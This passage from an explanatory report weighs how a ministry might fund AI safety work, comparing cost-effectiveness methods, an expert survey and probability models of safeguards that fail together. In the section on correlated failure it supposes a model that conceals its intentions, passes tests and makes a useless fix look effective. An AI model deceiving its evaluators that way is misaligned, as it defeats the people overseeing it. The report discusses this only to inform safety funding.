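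Low spending can also have a good reason. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that other funders may be holding back because they know something about a cause's importance or tractability. British officials, for instance, may have left out chip monitoring because most of the chips are abroad. In *tlevin's quick takes*, the blogger calls neglectedness an overused concept and would look directly at importance and tractability at current levels of spending, though neglectedness might still help someone scan thousands of causes. The ministry has only three proposals, so it can estimate what an extra pound would do in each.

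None of the three criteria specifically covers irreversible harm or timing. A funder can count irreversible harm under importance and a missed deadline under tractability, but has to remember to do so.

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a more exact method, which the funder has developed mostly for global health. Its unit of benefit is the value of one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units, and a grant normally has to produce at least 2,000 units per dollar, or one healthy year for every $50. For example, staff used the method to assess a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. The scanner would help only if regulators confirmed that it was accurate, countries with dangerous paint used it, and the lead content of paint fell as a result. Staff estimated the chance of each step and multiplied the chances together. They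 expected about 23,000 healthy years for $350,000, or around 6,500 units per dollar.

If the ministry applied the same bar to its £100 million ($134 million), the money would have to save about 2.7 million healthy years. If eight billion people would each lose 40 healthy years in an extinction, the programme would have to lower the risk by about one in 120,000. That reduction is roughly 40 times as large as the one in five million required by Shulman and Thornley's cautious method, which counted only American lives. Nobody can measure a change of either size, so the exercise is more useful for making the funder write down every step, including whether the safeguard will be ready in time. Coefficient Giving warns that its models can overvalue whatever is easy to measure, and in AI safety, counting tests is easier than judging a draft law.

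Some funders accept many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Karnofsky (2016) set out this policy for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in *Hits-based giving*. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats a grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. It cites the polio vaccine and the contraceptive pill as successes that began with risky donations.

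This reasoning can apply even to extinction. A grant that is certain to cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point and a grant with a 10 percent chance of cutting it by five points leave humanity with the same overall chance of survival, so a high chance of failure is no objection by itself. But if the second grant raised the risk by half a point in the other 90 percent of cases, it would lose nine tenths of its expected benefit. Coefficient Giving therefore asks how much damage a project could do if it were badly misguided, and looks for projects whose worst plausible case is acceptable. The method gives less protection against bad timing. Being willing to wait decades for results is an advantage in medicine, but if the shortest AI forecasts are right, work that takes that long would come too late.

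Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains why the funder also divides money between four broad views of how to do good, which emphasise global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and the welfare of animals as well as people. The funder thinks these views may have no common scale, because no evidence can settle how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a child's. Dividing money between views helps to decide how much AI safety gets compared with malaria, but the ministry's proposals do have a common scale, the chance of catastrophe. Two practical arguments for dividing money still apply to them. Good opportunities in any one field run out, and a funder that already has staff and contacts in several fields can expand whichever turns out best. With separate budgets, a funder that finds too few good grants for one can also save the rest of that money for later,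 as *Thresholds 1* suggests.

### What a survey of experts found

Funders can also ask specialists. In *Expert Survey*, conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied. About half of those who described their background worked in universities, and one worked mainly for a government.

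The experts rated each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. For tractability, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages. The table shows some of the results.

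| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3–4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |
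| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
| Restricting access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |

Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concern better tests of dangerous capabilities. The experts considered several kinds of security work just as important but thought $10 million would not be enough for them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend funding independent tests now and larger security programmes over two to five years.

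The survey can't rank the ministry's proposals, although its results seem to support the testing institute. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance, so nobody rated chip monitoring as a policy. Respondents also rated importance on the assumption that somebody would put the results into practice, and a test is worth little if nobody acts on what it finds. "Severe harm" means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage, so a costly but repairable accident counts the same as extinction. The two-year limit also works against slow projects.

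The order of the top areas is fragile too. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third. Different experts rated different areas, usually those they worked in, and may have favoured their own. A scale from 1 to 5 also cannot show that one problem is a thousand times as important as another. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many. The survey is good evidence that specialists saw useful, affordable work in testing, but it only weakly supports putting testing ahead of the other two investments.

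### When every safeguard must work, and when one is enough

Suppose that averting a catastrophe takes three things. Somebody has to detect the danger, somebody must have the power to halt the project, and researchers need a technical fix. Evaluation mainly improves detection, compute governance the power to halt, and alignment research the fix. Let the chances of success be *d* = 0.8 for detection, *h* = 0.2 for the halt and *f* = 0.5 for the fix, each independent of the others. The chance that all three succeed is

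*d* × *h* × *f* = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

Now suppose instead that any one of them would be enough. Catastrophe then comes only if all three fail, so the chance of averting it is

1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.92.

In a mixed case, a good enough fix might make a system safe even if nobody had noticed a danger, or detection and a halt together might prevent the catastrophe without a fix. The chance of preventing the catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *dh*), or 0.58. The table shows the effect, in percent, of a grant that raises one of the three chances by ten points.

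| What the grant improves | All three must work | Any one is enough | A fix alone, or detection plus a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 92 | 58 |
| Detection, from 80 to 90 | 9 | 96 | 59 |
| Power to halt, from 20 to 30 | 12 | 93 | 62 |
| Technical fix, from 50 to 60 | 9.6 | 93.6 | 66.4 |

Each structure favours a different investment. When all three safeguards must work, the grant should go to the weakest, the power to halt, because the other two are more likely to work and so an improvement there is more likely to matter. When any one is enough, the grant should go to the strongest, detection, because an improvement matters only when the other two fail, and the two weaker safeguards often fail together. In the mixed case, the grant should go to the fix.

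The funder therefore has to decide which structure holds before comparing scores. The structure in which any one of the three is enough hardly fits a testing institute that only publishes reports. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 needed all three steps: tests gave warning, the company slowed the model's development, and engineers strengthened the safeguards before release. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring worked but the automatic stop did not happen, so better detection would have helped little.

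A government can also require developers to stay below a cap until a regulator raises it, so that the halt no longer depends on detecting a danger first. In the case where all three must work, this raises the chance of success from 8 percent to 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5), compared with 9 percent from better tests.

When all three must work, ten points on the power to halt are worth four times as much as ten points on detection, but equal improvements rarely cost the same. The ministry should still buy better detection if ten points of it cost less than a quarter as much. The example treats a halt and a fix as independent, although a halt gives researchers more time. If that time made a fix more likely, the power to halt would be worth more than the table shows.

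### Safeguards that fail together

The 92 percent in the example holds only if the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance of a failure that defeats all three. A model might conceal its intentions so well that it passes the tests, makes a useless fix look effective and gives officials no reason to stop it. Competition could have a similar effect if it led companies to ignore warnings, resist a halt and skip expensive fixes.

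If there is a 15 percent chance that all three safeguards fail together, and each safeguard's overall chance of working stays the same, the chance that at least one works falls from 92 to about 83 percent. Perfecting all three for every other situation would raise it to only 85 percent, while cutting the chance of the shared failure to 5 percent would raise it to about 93. A fourth safeguard that works when the other three fail can therefore be a better investment than improving any of them, even if it looks unimpressive alone.

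Shared failures make backups less reliable, but they can help when all three investments must work. The chance that all three succeed rises from 8 to about 11 percent, because their successes also tend to occur together.

Krakovna gives an example of using two different safeguards against the same harm. Designers could tell an AI system directly to preserve breathable air, and also let it learn a general idea of harm that includes air pollution. If the system learned the general idea badly, the explicit instruction might still protect people.

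If one foundation pays for the testers, the researchers and the policy groups, a mistake by its staff can weaken all three at once. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that AI progress was increasing the returns to technical safety work. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been supporting some of that work independently.

### Several catastrophes at once

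AI safety competes for money with work on other dangers, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when projects are large, it can be a mistake to compare the benefits and costs of each one separately and carry out all those that pass.

In the simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and later. Faced with both disasters, society would give up as much as 40 percent to prevent one, so each project is worth doing on its own. But it would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, less than the 80 percent that the two separate amounts add up to. With a risk aversion of 2, total welfare is −5 if society prevents neither, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both. Preventing one is best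 because the first project leaves people with only 65 percent of their consumption, and giving up more would then lower welfare by more than preventing the second disaster would raise it.

Martin and Pindyck express the general rule in terms of utility. Let *B* be a project's benefit and *K* its cost, both as proportional changes in utility. Society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

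(1 + sum of all *B*) / (product of all (1 + *K*)).

Suppose project A has a benefit of 8 and a cost of 0.4, and project B has a benefit of 36 and a cost of 4. Their benefit-cost ratios are 20 and 9. Benefits add across projects but costs multiply, so the score for a set of projects is 1 plus the sum of their benefits, divided by the product of (1 + cost) for each project. A alone scores 9 / 1.4 = 6.4, B alone scores 37 / 5 = 7.4, and both together score 45 / 7 = 6.4. Society should therefore carry out only B, even though its ratio is lower.

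Choosing the best single project and then adding others can also miss the best plan. In one of their examples with three disasters, preventing the first is the best single project, but the best plan is to prevent only the other two.

Projects are easier to rank when society can pay to lower each risk partway. If costs also grow in a simple way, the best plan in the example above is to carry out all of A and about 37 percent of B. Projects then qualify in order of their benefit relative to the logarithm of (1 + *K*), but the threshold each must meet still depends on everything else society is doing.

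The ministry's £100 million is far too small to make a country noticeably poorer, so this effect hardly changes the ministry's choice. It matters for budgets like the 15.8 percent of GDP in Jones's baseline, and it can also appear when many small projects add up. If preventing each of many identical disasters costs 1.5 percent of consumption and is worth 2 percent, society should prevent only 17 of them when risk aversion is 2, and only 6 when it is 4. When risk aversion is 1, society can judge each project separately.

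The disasters in this model make people poorer but don't kill them, and can happen repeatedly. Projects that prevent extinction affect each other's value differently. Suppose two independent threats each have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, so the chance of surviving both is 25 percent. Removing one threat raises that chance to 50 percent, and removing the other as well raises it to 100 percent, so the second project adds twice as many percentage points as the first. Progress against engineered pandemics therefore makes AI safety more valuable, because more people would live to benefit from it.

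### Resilience as a rival claim

The ministry could also spend its money on helping society to withstand a dangerous AI system after its release. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* divides protection into three layers. Prevention makes the release of a dangerous system less likely, response keeps a local catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from destroying humanity's future. If a dangerous release has a 20 percent chance, and each further step has a 50 percent chance once the one before it has happened, the overall risk is

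0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 percent.

Halving any of the three brings the total down to 2.5 percent, so the money should go wherever the same proportional reduction costs least. Founders Pledge suggests ways to disconnect a dangerous system quickly, training to help officials resist blackmail, and better protection against pandemics that a hostile system might start. Some of these overlap with the ministry's proposals, since a tool for shutting down data centres is also a form of compute governance.

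Founders Pledge argues that resilience works against several threats at once, still helps if prevention fails, and gets little money from philanthropists. It also expects resilience to be easier than prevention, because competition makes dangerous releases hard to stop while governments already know how to manage crises. Most of this is plausible for attacks by people who use AI, but it is less convincing for a system much more capable than its opponents, since training officials to resist manipulation may achieve little against it. Founders Pledge gives no figures to show that resilience is easier, and it asks readers to donate to its own fund.

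The argument from neglectedness also depends on where the money comes from. In Britain, most of the government's £415 million for AI security already goes to defences against attacks and disease, so another £100 million there would probably do less than the first. Planning costs much less. Founders Pledge gave the Center for a New American Security $156,770 to study how the US government could detect and respond to advanced AI threats. The ministry could fund similar work for about a thousandth of its budget, without giving up any of its three proposals.

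Other kinds of resilience, such as preparing for global farming disasters, have little to do with AI. *Saving expected lives at $10 apiece?*, a forum post by an advocate of such preparation, puts the cost of saving a life in its title. If each life meant 40 healthy years, the price would be 25 cents a year, 200 times better than Coefficient Giving's bar. A claim that strong deserves suspicion, but it rests on estimates of rare disasters, as the case for AI safety does, so the ministry should question the assumptions behind both in the same way.

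### Governments, foundations and small donors

Two funders who agree on every probability may still be right to spend their money differently, most clearly because they differ in legal authority. In the example where all three safeguards must work, the power to halt was the least likely to work. A government can strengthen it by passing a law, while a foundation can only pay people to study and draft one. Suppose the foundation's grant could raise either the chance of a halt from 20 to 22 percent or the chance of a fix from 50 to 60 percent. The chance that all three safeguards work would rise from 8 to 8.8 percent in the first case and to 9.6 percent in the second, so the foundation should fund alignment research even though the halt is more likely to fail.

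How widely a donor should spread its grants also depends on its size. A foundation that provides much of a field's money soon uses up the best opportunities in any one area, so it has to fund several. Coefficient Giving does this but thinks that smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area. A donor with £20,000 will not exhaust the good opportunities in alignment research, and other people's grants already provide variety. But if hundreds of small donors follow the same adviser, together they have the same effect as one large funder and need to diversify too.

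Governments usually tolerate failure least, because ministers have to justify their decisions to voters and a programme in which most projects fail is hard to defend. Cari Tuna of Coefficient Giving told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the freedom to take risks is one of philanthropy's most underused advantages. A small donor has that freedom but may find the results discouraging. If five grants each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, there is a 59 percent chance that all of them fail. With 100 such grants, that chance is almost zero. The disappointment does not make the five grants less valuable to the world, but a donor who would give up after five failures may do more good through a shared fund. Governments, however, can pay for very large programmes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that they take on the security research that experts considered important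 but too expensive for a $10 million grant.

All three kinds of funder should count only what others would not pay for anyway. If the Treasury would replace 70 percent of a foundation's gift to a testing institute, a £10 million gift adds only £3 million to testing and frees the rest in public money for other purposes. A gift can also bring in money from another funder. According to Coefficient Giving, some policy groups want any single funder to provide only a minority of their income, so a dollar from a new donor can allow them to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Good Ventures also passes up some opportunities that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, such as conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not be a good fit for Good Ventures. A small donor can be more useful there than in a programme that a large foundation already wants to fund.

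Funders can also leave a gap when each expects another to fill it, as when a ministry and foundations each assume the other will pay to develop chip inspections. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments publish the research gaps they consider most urgent. A ministry could also list what it has decided not to fund, which would cost almost nothing and show other funders where their money is likely to make a difference.
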